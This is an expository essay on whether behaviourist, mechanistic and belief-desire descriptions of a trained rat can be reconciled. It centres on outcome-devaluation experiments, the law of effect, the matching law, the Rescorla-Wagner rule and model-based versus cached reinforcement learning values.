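# Describing one agent by its behaviour, its mechanism and its beliefs and desires, and whether the three descriptions can be reconciled

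## One trained rat and three ways to describe it

Psychologists and philosophers describe animals in three main ways. A behaviourist description refers only to observable stimuli, responses and their consequences, with no claim about what is inside the agent. An architectural description sets out the agent's internal parts, what each one stores or computes, and how they connect. An intentional description refers to mental states that are about something, chiefly beliefs and desires. ("Intentional" here means "about something", not "deliberate".) Scientists who study animal learning use all three, sometimes together, and philosophers of mind have long argued over how they relate. The laboratory rat suits the question well because an experimenter can control almost everything it learns about its task.

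Conditioning, the kind of learning at issue here, has two forms. In classical or Pavlovian conditioning, a stimulus comes to produce a response because it has occurred together with another event, such as food. A rat that hears a tone before each delivery of food starts to approach the food tray when the tone sounds, even though approaching doesn't bring the food. In instrumental conditioning, the consequences of an action change how often the animal performs it. A rat that gets food when it presses a lever presses the lever more often. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, distinguishes the two by what the food depends on, which is a cue in classical conditioning and the animal's own response in instrumental conditioning.

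### The experiment

An experiment from the University of Cambridge involved both kinds of conditioning. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food (the lever food) and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing (the free food). One was sugar pellets and the other grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. Adams and Dickinson ran the experiment twice, once with the two foods on separate days and once with the foods in strict alternation within each session.

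The training was short. Nelson reports that each rat earned 50 pellets while every press produced one, then 50 more on a schedule where presses produced a pellet unpredictably, about one time in nine. In total, each rat made roughly 500 presses for 100 pellets.

The experimenters then withdrew the lever and made one of the foods unattractive by letting the rats eat it and making them ill with lithium chloride. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) mentions several such pairings, and Perez and Dickinson add that the treatment continued until a rat refused the food even when it was freely available. Making a reward unattractive after training is called outcome devaluation. (Other experimenters do it by letting the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test.) The aversion comes from classical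 conditioning, since the rat rejects the taste because illness followed it. The devalued food was the lever food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group.

Accounts differ on where this happened. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, says it happened away from the training situation, which matches the standard procedure Butterfill describes for philosophy students in *Lecture 16*. Perez and Dickinson mention only that the lever was withdrawn. Either way, the rats couldn't press the lever during this phase, so pressing never led to illness or to a pellet the rat already disliked.

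Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced no food. In both runs, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food.

The interpretation of this result depends heavily on the control group. Sickness might make a rat sluggish, wary of the chamber or less interested in food generally, and any of these would reduce pressing even in a rat that had learned nothing about what the lever produced. But the control rats had also been sick and had also developed an aversion to a food they used to eat. In later tests where the rats could relearn the task, Adams and Dickinson checked that the two groups' aversions were comparably strong. The groups differed in whether the food they now avoided was the one that pressing had produced. So the rats had in some form learned which food went with the lever, and most of the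 philosophical difficulty is in saying what form that learning took.

Balleine and colleagues review experiments in which rats got sick only once after pressing for sucrose. These rats pressed less only if they could taste the sucrose again before the test, as though they had to find out that they no longer liked it. Robert Rescorla, another learning theorist, found that rats pressed less after a single pairing even without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of how close the response comes to the food in the rat's sequence of actions. The 1981 rats had several pairings, so they encountered the food again after first getting sick.

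### Why the test has no food in it

In an extinction test, the experimenter withholds the reward, so the animal can use only what it learned before. If pellets had kept coming, a rat in the experimental group would have pressed the lever, received a pellet it now found disgusting, and pressed less from then on. The rat would not have needed to know what the lever produces, because each disgusting pellet would have punished the press before it.

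An earlier study by Adams shows that the worry is real. Nelson recounts that Adams trained rats to press for sucrose pellets and then put them off the pellets with lithium chloride. These rats pressed as much as rats whose pellets were still good in the extinction test, but less once pressing delivered pellets again. If Adams had tested them only with food, they would have looked just like rats that know what the lever brings.

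Because the food is withheld, any rat will gradually stop pressing the lever, so a fall in pressing within one group would mean very little. The result has to be a difference between two groups.

### One rat, described three times

A rat from the experimental group has pressed a lever for sugar pellets, received grain pellets without pressing, and then learned to reject sugar. It is now back in the chamber with the lever.

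A behaviourist works from a record of which stimuli were present, how often the rat pressed, and what followed each press. The main posit is a regularity, classically Edward Thorndike's law of effect. Under this law, actions become more frequent in situations where they bring desirable consequences and less frequent where they bring undesirable ones. Blaisdell's behaviourist says the chicken crossed the road because it had crossed many times before and something satisfying had followed each time. Similarly, the rat's pressing in this chamber has been rewarded a hundred times and has never done any harm. The same is true for the control rats, so on the law of effect alone, the two groups should press equally.

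An architectural description is a hypothesis about what the rat stores and how the stored items are connected. The evidence for it is the same press counts, plus any findings from brain damage, drugs and recordings. One proposal is that the rat stores only a link from the sight of the lever to the act of pressing. Food strengthens this link, but the rat stores nothing about the food. Another proposal is that the rat stores a link from pressing to sugar pellets, and what it does depends on what the pellets are worth to it now. So a rat with only the lever-to-press link should press as much as the controls, while a rat that uses the press-to-sugar link should press less.

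The evidence for an intentional description is what the rat does across a range of circumstances, given what it has had the chance to learn. The description attributes to the rat an instrumental belief that pressing the lever causes sugar pellets to arrive, and a desire for the pellets. Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that neither explains behaviour alone, and that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Illness has removed the rat's desire but not its belief, so it should press less than a control rat, which still wants what it believes the lever will bring. Perez and Dickinson explain the purpose of the devaluation in nearly these words.

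The rats pressed less, which counts against the law of effect in its simple form and against the proposal that this rat stores only a lever-to-press link. A behaviourist can still look for a richer regularity, one that connects what happens to a food with the responses that used to earn it, so the result doesn't favour intentional descriptions over behaviourist ones in general. Some architectural descriptions predicted the result and others didn't. The test decides between particular accounts of the rat, and accounts of quite different kinds can pass it.

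It can also be hard to tell which kind of description one is reading. "The rat has learned a stimulus-response association" may be a behaviourist summary of what the rat does when the lever is present. It may equally be an architectural claim about what the rat has stored. Blaisdell uses it in this second sense, drawing a box around the stimulus and the response to show what has been learned and leaving the food outside.

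Describing the rat by its beliefs is also imprecise, because it is unclear whether the rat expects sugar pellets, something sweet, or whatever drops into the tray. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who denied that animals think, argued that only speech could settle such questions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*. The experiment narrows the options a little, since a rat that expected only "food" would have had no reason to treat the two spoiled foods differently. For a related reason, Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, insists on studying whole classes of sensory inputs, because a single episode can be interpreted any way one likes. Learning theorists have since turned the idea into explicit tests for belief and for desire.

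### Marr, Dennett and Newell

Three older schemes look as though they might already cover this ground.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that an information-processing device must be explained at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the physical level covers the hardware that carries them out. For the rat, a computational account might be "perform the action whose outcome is worth most at present". An algorithmic account would specify how the rat stores the connection between lever and pellet, and a physical account would name the brain tissue. An architectural description includes both the algorithmic and physical levels. The intentional description is closest to the computational level, because both make the rat's choice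 look sensible. But the two differ, since Marr's own example of a device that computes was a cash register, which adds sums, and nobody supposes that a cash register has beliefs about prices.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting a system, which he called stances. In the physical stance, we predict from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how people predict an alarm clock without opening it. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, names Dennett as one of two influential advocates of using intentional language for animals. The intentional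 stance is the closest of the three to an intentional description, but it assumes rationality from the outset, and we judge it by how well it predicts. A psychologist who says that the rat has a belief about sugar may be making a stronger claim, that some state of the rat has that content and helps to cause the pressing, and may want evidence before accepting it. A further difficulty is that rats trained for much longer often keep pressing for food that they will no longer eat.

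The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed another scheme in *The Knowledge Level* (1982). Engineers already described computers at several levels, from electronic devices up through circuits to the symbol level of programs and data structures. Newell added the knowledge level on top. A system at that level has goals, actions and knowledge, and it follows one principle: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Because sugar is no longer one of the rat's goals, the principle gives it no reason to press, much as the belief and desire account does. Knowledge in Newell's sense has no internal structure, so we need the lower levels to explain how the rat holds the information that pressing brings sugar, and whether it holds it in one place or several.

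The schemes of Marr, Dennett and Newell each divide up what the architectural description of the rat covers as a whole. None of them has an obvious place for a purely behaviourist description, because someone who extrapolates from the rat's past rates of pressing assumes no computation, design or rationality and does not appeal to physics. This omission matters particularly for the rat, since stimulus-response theories shaped the study of instrumental learning for most of the twentieth century.

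### A level is not a size

All three descriptions concern the whole rat, although the word "level" suggests a series running from molecules to cells to brain regions to the whole animal. The behaviourist counts the rat's presses, and the intentional description attributes the desire for sugar to the rat, not to a region of its brain. An architectural description does mention parts, but it uses them to explain the whole rat's pressing. Some of those parts have no clear size anyway. For example, we identify a link from pressing to sugar pellets by what it stores, and it might be spread over a good deal of tissue.

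The same kind of description can also apply to things of very different sizes. A physiologist who records only which inputs make a single neuron fire has something much like a behaviourist description of a cell. Theorists have applied the kind of analysis that belongs to Marr's computational level to individual synapses. So the descriptions of the rat's presses, its mechanism and its beliefs differ in vocabulary and in what counts as evidence for them, not in scale.

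The three descriptions are about the same rat, so they could amount to the same claim, to different claims that are compatible, or to claims that cannot all be true. Perhaps "the rat believes that pressing brings sugar" is only shorthand for a pattern in its pressing, including how the pressing would decrease if someone spoiled the sugar. Perhaps the sentence states a further fact about the rat, and a stored link between pressing and sugar makes it true. Or perhaps, if one psychologist holds that the rat presses because pressing was rewarded in the past and another holds that it presses because it wants sugar, at least one of them is wrong.

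## Describing the animal by stimulus and response

The basic unit of a behaviourist description is the stimulus-response regularity, a generalisation of the form "an animal with training record H, when it meets stimulus S, makes response R with probability p, or at a certain rate". For example, a hungry rat that has earned a hundred pellets by pressing a lever might press ten times a minute whenever the lever is within reach. An observer must be able to identify H, S and R without knowing what the animal perceives, expects or wants. The generalisation must also hold on untested occasions, because otherwise it would only list what the animal has already done.

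The words "stimulus" and "response" are less precise than they look. Ayers (1984), in *Psychological Behaviorism, Explanation and Action*, discusses the psychologist Sigmund Koch's complaint that behaviourists sometimes used them for physical events and sometimes for something coarser. In an experimental chamber, the response is a bar press, and experimenters mostly ignore the movements that produce it, which makes responses easier to count. A rat that presses once with its paw and once with its nose has made the same response twice. But if food after paw presses also makes nose presses more frequent, a law about particular movements will not cover that effect, so the behaviourist has to define the response by what it does to the bar.

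### Three doctrines with one name

Nearly every psychologist is a behaviourist in the loose sense of wanting behavioural evidence for claims about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this attitude from three logically independent doctrines.

Methodological behaviourism is the rule that psychologists should study behaviour and not mental states. John Watson, its best-known advocate, argued that a science needs public evidence and that mental states are private. The rule doesn't imply that mental states are unreal, or that the words for them mean anything unusual.

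Analytical behaviourism is a claim about what mental words mean. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, held that every meaningful psychological statement can be translated into one about physical behaviour. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), treated many mental words as names for dispositions. Calling a glass brittle means that it would break if struck. In the same way, saying that someone believes it will rain means, roughly, that they would take an umbrella, cancel the picnic and so on.

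The philosopher Roderick Chisholm objected that these translations fail unless they include other mental words. Suppose "the rat believes that pressing brings sugar" means "the rat would press if it could reach the lever". A rat that no longer wants sugar might have the belief and still not press. We could add "if it wanted sugar", but "wanted" is another mental word. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that an analytical behaviourist might avoid this circularity by translating a whole group of mental words at once, but nobody has produced such a translation for even a modest vocabulary.

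Another objection, from Braddon-Mitchell's *Behaviourism, analytic* (1998), is that we ordinarily take jealousy to cause jealous behaviour. If jealousy is the tendency to behave that way, it can't cause the tendency, because nothing causes itself. Ryle would have accepted this. He thought that "it broke because it was brittle" explains the breakage by bringing it under a law-like generalisation, without naming an event inside the glass. That explains the breakage in a sense, but it doesn't explain why this glass is brittle and the next one isn't.

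Psychological behaviourism is a research programme that aims to explain what animals do from stimuli, responses, learning histories and reinforcement (events such as food that make the preceding response more frequent). B. F. Skinner developed it furthest and called his version radical behaviourism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Skinner held all three doctrines to some degree, since he also thought that mental terms should be translated into behavioural ones where psychologists couldn't do without them. (Some philosophers now argue from neuroscience that such terms should be eliminated instead.) Skinner accepted that people have private thoughts, but he counted thinking as behaviour inside the skin and expected the same laws to cover it.

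Clark Hull and Edward Tolman, who also worked with rats and called themselves behaviourists, disagreed with Skinner about inner variables. Both put unobserved quantities between the stimulus and the response. Of the three doctrines, only Skinner's research programme offers laws about how much a rat will press a lever. A failed prediction about lever pressing therefore doesn't refute Ryle, and Skinner's programme can survive a failed translation of "belief".

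### From the law of effect to the matching law

Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a platform. The cats escaped faster over successive trials, but the improvement was gradual and uneven, so Thorndike concluded that they had not suddenly understood the latch. In *Animal Intelligence* (1911) he stated the law of effect, that a response becomes more firmly connected with a situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less firmly connected when discomfort does. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. By the early 1930s he had largely given up the part about discomfort, because punishment seemed to do little to weaken a connection.

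Thorndike's phrase "more firmly connected" goes beyond behaviour, as it suggests a bond inside the animal. A strict behaviourist keeps only the claim about frequency, but that claim risks being empty. If a reinforcer is by definition whatever makes the preceding response more frequent, then reinforcers can't fail to do so. Paul Meehl answered in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950) that we can discover that sugar strengthens lever pressing and then predict that it will also strengthen chain pulling, which could be false. Such predictions do sometimes fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that food may have no visible effect on how often even a hungry animal responds.

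The law of effect doesn't tell us how much more often an animal will respond. Richard Herrnstein supplied a quantity in 1961, from experiments in which pigeons could peck either of two keys. Let B₁ and B₂ be the rates of response on the two options and r₁ and r₂ the rates of reward they yield. The matching law is

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = r₁ / (r₁ + r₂).

Suppose a rat gets 40 rewards an hour from one lever and 20 from another. The matching law predicts that 40/60 of its presses, or two thirds, will be on the first lever. If the second lever then yields 80 rewards an hour instead of 20, the predicted share for the first falls to 40/120, or one third. The first lever still yields 40 rewards an hour, so a version of the law of effect that considers each response separately would not predict the drop.

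Whether a match is informative depends on the schedule of reward. If each lever gave food on every tenth press, the shares of presses and food would match however the rat divided its presses, because food would be proportional to presses. Herrnstein used schedules on which a reward became available after an unpredictable interval and stayed available until the next peck. The rate of reward then depends only weakly on the rate of pecking, so a match is informative. Later studies often found that animals favour the richer option slightly less than the law predicts, and in 1974 William Baum added an exponent and a bias term to allow for this.

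The matching law shows that a behaviourist description can make exact, testable predictions using only counts. But it describes averages over a session, so it doesn't predict the next press, and quite different moment-to-moment rules for choosing a lever can produce the same averages.

### An unobserved number

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for classical conditioning in 1972. It assigns each stimulus an associative strength, V, which represents how strongly the stimulus has come to predict an event such as food. On every trial, the strength of each stimulus present changes by

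ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here α reflects how noticeable the stimulus is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the food or other event. λ is the most associative strength that the event can support, and is zero if the event doesn't occur. ΣV is the combined associative strength of all the stimuli present. The bracket is the difference between what occurs and what the stimuli together predict, and the animal learns in proportion to that difference.

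If a tone always comes before food, with αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1, V rises on the first trial by 0.2 × (1 − 0), to 0.2. On the second it rises by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, to 0.36. On the third it rises by 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128, to 0.488. The steps shrink because the food is less surprising each time.

The rule was built partly to explain an experiment by Leon Kamin. Kamin's rats were already pressing a lever for food, and he measured their fear of a stimulus by how much less they pressed when it came on. One group had 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock, then 8 in which the noise and a light together preceded the shock. A control group had only the 8 trials with both. Kamin then presented the light alone. He divided the number of presses during the light by that number plus the presses in an equal period just before it, so a score of 0.5 means the light made no difference and a score of 0 means the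 rat stopped pressing altogether. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (1969) Kamin reported a score of 0.05 for the control rats and 0.45 for the rats that had learned about the noise first. Rats that had never seen the light before the test scored 0.44.

Both groups had eight pairings of light and shock, so a law that counts pairings would predict equal fear of the light. What the rats already knew about the noise had blocked learning about the light, so psychologists call the effect blocking. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this effect. With the same illustrative values for both stimuli, the noise reaches a strength of about 0.97 after 16 trials. When the light is added, only 0.03 of the shock remains unpredicted, which the two stimuli share, so the light ends with a strength of about 0.014. In the control group, the two stimuli share nearly all of λ, and the light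 reaches about 0.49.

Nobody observes V, so whether the rule is still a behaviourist description depends on what V is supposed to be. In 1948, Kenneth MacCorquodale and Meehl distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable only summarises a relation between things we can observe. Ayers gives the example of hunger, which a behaviourist can define by relating hours without food to response to food, without mentioning a feeling. A hypothetical construct is something the theorist supposes to exist and to have properties beyond the summary. If V is an intervening variable, Rescorla and Wagner's equation is a compact way to calculate responses from past trials. If V is a quantity that the rat's brain stores and updates, the same equation is an architectural hypothesis.

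Even as a summary, V leaves out some of the past that still affects the animal, because it gives each stimulus only one number. A tone that has lost its strength because food stopped coming and a tone that the rat has never heard both have V near zero, so they ought to produce the same behaviour. But after a rest, the old tone regains some of its power to produce the response, an effect known since Ivan Pavlov's work with dogs.

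### Skinner's argument for leaving out inner states

If hidden variables such as V are useful, we need a reason not to look for them inside the animal. Skinner offered one in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant", in the words that the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 3* reproduces. His example was thirst. It doesn't help to be told that a rat will drink if we make it thirsty, unless we also know how to make it thirsty. Once we know that (by withholding water, for instance), we can relate the withholding to the drinking and leave thirst out. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

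1. The animal's environment, past and present, lawfully determines its inner state.
2. The inner state lawfully determines the response.
3. So the environment and the response are lawfully related.
4. Anyone who wants to predict or control the response must go back to the environment anyway.
5. Information about the inner state may throw light on the relation between environment and response, but cannot alter it.
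6. So a science of behaviour can do without inner states.

Critics have doubted that the environment determines the inner state in the way Skinner needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that a history of reinforcement affects an animal only as the animal represents it. Someone who has been rewarded many times for pointing at ice cream may still not point, because they don't recognise what is in front of them as ice cream. A behaviourist can reply that the person's history also explains this failure, perhaps because the light was bad or they had never seen that flavour. But that reply assumes a suitable history exists without showing that it does. In a review on chomsky.info (1971), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided Skinner's claims into those about what science has discovered and those about what it must discover. The premise that environment fixes inner state, for every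 animal and every response, belongs largely to the second group.

The claim that the inner state determines the response also needs qualification. A thirsty rat may stay away from water because it fears the place where the water is. Skinner would trace the fear to its own outside causes and include those as well. His argument can then continue, but with a network of causes instead of a chain from one cause to one response. If every link is lawful, the relation between environment and response is lawful too, but it may be far too complicated for anyone to find by looking at environment and response alone.

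Prediction may not always have to go back to the environment. Suppose a rat arrives from another laboratory without a record of when it last drank. We could predict its drinking better from a blood test than from anything we know of its past. Skinner could accept this, since in the extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 6* he allows that an inner determiner may be helpful. But he denies that it explains behaviour until it has itself been explained. This standard is too high. The rat's history has causes too, including the experimenter's decision to use sugar, and the history can explain the rat's behaviour before we have explained that decision. Experimenters can change the environment, which gave Skinner a practical reason to stop there. That is a good reason for a science of control to study environments, but it doesn't show that inner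 causes fail to explain behaviour.

Sober (2017), in *Methodological Behaviorism, Causal Chains, and Causal Forks*, argues that when two environmental causes contribute to the same behaviour, the hypothesis that both work through one inner state affects what we should predict about environment and behaviour. The premise that knowledge of the inner state cannot alter the relation between environment and response sounds almost trivial for a single causal chain. If a rat drinks a certain amount after a day without water, it will go on doing so whatever we come to believe about thirst.

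The psychologist Neal Miller used thirst to show how assuming an inner state can simplify a description by stimulus and response. An experimenter can withhold water from a rat, feed it dry food or give it salt solution, and then measure how much it drinks, how much bitter quinine it tolerates in the water, or how fast it presses a lever for water. Three treatments and three measures give nine separate relations to discover. If all three treatments act through a single state of thirst, there are only six, three leading into thirst and three leading out. In that case, if a dose of salt and a day without water lead to equal drinking, they should also lead to equal lever pressing, even if nobody has tried the salt with the lever.

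A behaviourist can measure all nine relations and then state them without mentioning thirst, so inner states aren't needed to record results already obtained. They may still be needed to predict the result of a combination no one has tried. Since a stimulus-response regularity is supposed to cover untried cases, Skinner's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports.

### Rats that learned a maze for nothing

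In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik found a famous problem for the law of effect. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots their results for three groups of hungry rats over 22 days. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, each rat had one run a day, and on day 12 the third group, which had found food only once, did as well as the group that had found it every day.

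By the morning of day 12, one group had received eleven rewards and the other one. If each reward slightly strengthens the turns that led to it, a single reward should have brought a small improvement and also strengthened any wrong turns the rats took on day 11. Tolman called the result latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the route during the unrewarded days while showing little sign of it. Ormrod (2008) draws the usual conclusion that learning can occur without a change in behaviour, and that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists had thought.

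Behaviourists replied that something may have been rewarding even the rats that never found food, since they too made somewhat fewer errors as the days passed. The experimenter lifted each rat out when it reached the end, and being taken out of a maze could be a reward. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004, counts it as a persistent error to say that the experiments show unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. That criticism is fair, because what happens before the food arrives does seem to matter. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats, in which later learning depended significantly on the kind of earlier exposure. Some rats had only been given practice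 at being confined, while others had explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending when they reached the still empty place where food would later be.

Even if a hidden reward preserves the claim that learning needs reinforcement, the simple law of effect still fails. If leaving the maze had reinforced the correct turns all along, the rats should already have been running the maze well by day 10, and they were not. The experiment also poses a problem for a common behaviourist definition of learning. Gallistel (1998), in *Behaviourism, methodological and scientific*, lists among the assumptions of radical behaviourism that learning is a change in the relation between responses and the stimuli that control them. The unrewarded rats learned a good deal in ten days, although that relation changed rather little. A behaviourist could reply that learning changes what the rat would do if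 food appeared. Hull similarly added an incentive term to his theory, so that reward could affect how vigorously a rat used what it had learned. Both changes can account for the result, but they add something between the stimulus and the response that a day's running times do not reveal.

Tolman drew a bolder conclusion, that rats acquire a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. He rejected stimulus-response theorists' favourite comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard, a comparison that *Goals and Habits in the Brain* also describes. Latent learning alone doesn't establish a map, because a rat could have learned a chain of facts about which turn leads to which corridor. In one of his tests for a map, Tolman trained 56 rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it to see whether they would take a new direct path. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of such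 experiments, found poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts. This weakens the case for maps but doesn't affect the latent learning result from day 12.

### Putting the whole history into the stimulus

The devalued lever food poses a different problem for the law of effect. The maze rats improved after a single reward, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less although nothing bad had ever followed a press. The matching law cannot explain this either, because it counts the rewards an option has yielded and does not account for later changes in the food's value. The Rescorla-Wagner rule has the same problem in classical conditioning. Peter Holland and Rescorla reported in 1975 that rats responded less to a signal for food after the experimenters had devalued the food, by satiating the rats or by spinning them at high speed after they ate. The signal was absent during the devaluation,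 so the rule predicts no change in V.

A behaviourist can still reply that the two groups of Adams and Dickinson's rats had different histories, because illness had followed a different food in each. If H includes everything that has ever happened to the rat, the response is a function of the present stimulus and the whole history, R = f(S, H), and the two groups no longer count as the same case. The same function covers the maze rats, because their ten days of exploration are part of H.

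This version is hard to refute, and that is one of its faults. No two rats have exactly the same history, and a single rat's history changes from day to day. If H includes every detail, each case occurs only once, and f is in effect a table with one entry for each possible life. Such a table would be true of the rat but would predict nothing until someone had filled it in. Heyes reports Dennett's concession that a behaviourist can always fit the data by adding contextual variables, and that someone keen to find minds in animals can always fit them by adding more complex beliefs. To learn anything from the devaluation experiment, the behaviourist must say in advance which parts of the history matter and how they combine.

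A usable rule might be that pressing declines if it has produced a food and the animal has since become ill after eating that food. This is a regularity about observable events, and someone could have tested it before 1981. But satiety has the same effect as illness, so the rule needs a clause for that too. Experiments with a single illness gave conflicting results on whether the rat had to taste the food again, so another clause must cover whatever explains the difference. Rats with much longer training often keep pressing, which requires a third. Each clause is legitimate, but the list doesn't explain why illness and satiety have the same effect when they have little in common physically.

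"The rat no longer wants the food" and "the food has a low value for the rat at present" both supply a reason. The behaviourist can treat the food's current value as an intervening variable, as Ayers describes for hunger, linking the various treatments to the rat's refusal of the food. That restores most of the lost economy, but it still doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because both had come to refuse one of the two foods. The rule also has to combine two episodes that the rat never experienced together, one in which pressing produced sugar and one in which sugar preceded illness. The two are linked by the food that appeared in both.

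The rat's earlier presses could affect its behaviour in the test only through some change they had left in the rat. Skinner accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his remark that the organism "is not empty", and he expected physiologists to describe what training does to it. So the full historical rule works only for animals that have kept a trace of which food the lever produced, in a form that a later illness can affect. A behaviourist may decline to say what that trace is or where to look for it. The record of presses and pellets during training does not show whether a particular rat has this trace.

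## Describing the animal by its internal mechanism

To count as a theory of the mechanism, a description of an animal's parts and their connections must also imply which changes to those parts would change its behaviour. Suppose a rat stores a link from lever pressing to sugar pellets and, separately, a record of how much it likes sugar. Damage to the link alone should leave the rat's appetite for sugar unchanged, but changes in that appetite should no longer affect how much the rat presses the lever.

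Describing an animal's mechanism takes more than listing its neurons. In 1986, John White and colleagues published a wiring diagram of all 302 neurons in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but the diagram doesn't show what each neuron's activity does for the worm or how the connections change when the worm learns. The parts of a mechanism can be single cells, as in the sea slug *Aplysia*, where physiologists traced the weakening of a reflex to particular connections between neurons. For the rat, theorists usually define a part by what it stores and then look for the tissue that stores it.

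A formula can fit the data without describing a mechanism. A psychologist can estimate the exponent in Baum's version of the matching law from a rat's lever presses without supposing that anything in the rat has that value. Likewise, V, the associative strength in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, describes part of the mechanism only if the brain stores it.

### Two ways to value a press

The leading hypotheses about the trained rat's mechanism come from reinforcement learning, the computational theory of how a system can learn from rewards which actions to take. In this theory, the value of an action is how much reward the system predicts it will bring. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) compares a system that stores these values with one that calculates them when the animal has to choose.

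A cached value is a stored number for how well an action has paid in the past, with no record of which outcome it produced. After every press, the system moves the number part of the way towards whatever the press has just yielded:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α[r − Q(press)].

Q(press) is the cached value, r is the worth of what arrived, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose that half of all presses yield a pellet worth 1 and the rest yield nothing, worth 0. With α = 0.1 and a starting value of 0, a pellet after the first press raises the value to 0.1. If the second press yields nothing, the value drops to 0.09, and a pellet after the third raises it to 0.181. After many presses it fluctuates around 0.5. A food worth half as much that arrived after every press would also lead to 0.5, so the value alone isn't enough to work out what the food was or how often it came.

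In practice a rat has to press the lever and then go to the food tray, so no food follows the press directly. The system can deal with this by moving the value of the press towards the value it has already stored for the next step:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α[Q(enter tray) − Q(press)].

Entering the tray gains value first, because it leads straight to food, and the press then gains value because it leads to entering the tray. Theorists call this bootstrapping. The rat doesn't need to remember the whole sequence, but any change in what the tray contains takes several trials to affect the value of the press.

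A planning system, also called a model-based system, works out an action's value from its predicted outcome and that outcome's current value. It has to store these two things separately. It can learn the probability that pressing brings a pellet by a rule of the same form as before:

P(pellet | press) ← P(pellet | press) + α[x − P(pellet | press)],

where x is 1 if a pellet arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The worth of a pellet, U(pellet), can change whenever the rat eats one or gets sick afterwards, even if there is no lever in sight. When the rat has the chance to press, the system combines the two:

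Q(press) = P(pellet | press) × U(pellet) + P(nothing | press) × U(nothing).

At the end of training this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the cached value.

Then the rat gets sick after eating the pellets, and a pellet's worth drops to −1. The planning system's calculation is now 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. The cached value is still 0.5, because it changes only after a press, and the rat hasn't been able to press.

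Daw and colleagues convert values into behaviour by making the probability of each action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the animal favours the better option. If the alternative to pressing is worth 0 and β is 3, a rat that relies on the cached value presses about 82% of the time, as it did before the illness, while a rat that plans presses about 18% of the time.

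The rats get no pellets during the extinction test, so the cached value declines towards zero at the same rate in both groups. If pressing then produces pellets again, each pellet lowers the cached value for a rat that now finds them disgusting. If the value starts at 0.5, the first pellet lowers it to 0.35, and if half of all presses produce a pellet, it falls below zero after about seven presses on average. The rats in Adams's earlier study likewise pressed less only once the spoiled pellets returned.

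Psychologists use separate terms, "habit" and "goal-directed action", for the behaviour itself. A habit is a learned response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the current value of its outcome. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal has learned about the action's outcome and on that outcome's current value. A cached value would explain a habit, and a planning system would explain a goal-directed action. But a habit could have another mechanism, such as the direct bond between situation and response that Thorndike described, so observing a habit does not show that the animal uses a cached value.

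### Long training

In 1982, Adams reported an experiment in which some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500 before he paired the pellets with illness. In the extinction test, the rats that had made 100 presses pressed less than controls whose pellets had not been paired with illness. The rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as their controls, although they too had an aversion to the pellets. On the usual interpretation, pressing began as a goal-directed action and became a habit.

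Neither mechanism alone can explain this. A planning system would produce the result of the shorter training and a cached value would produce the result of the longer training, but both would have learned most of what they could within the first hundred rewards. A rat with both also needs something that determines which one controls its lever pressing, and long training must somehow affect that.

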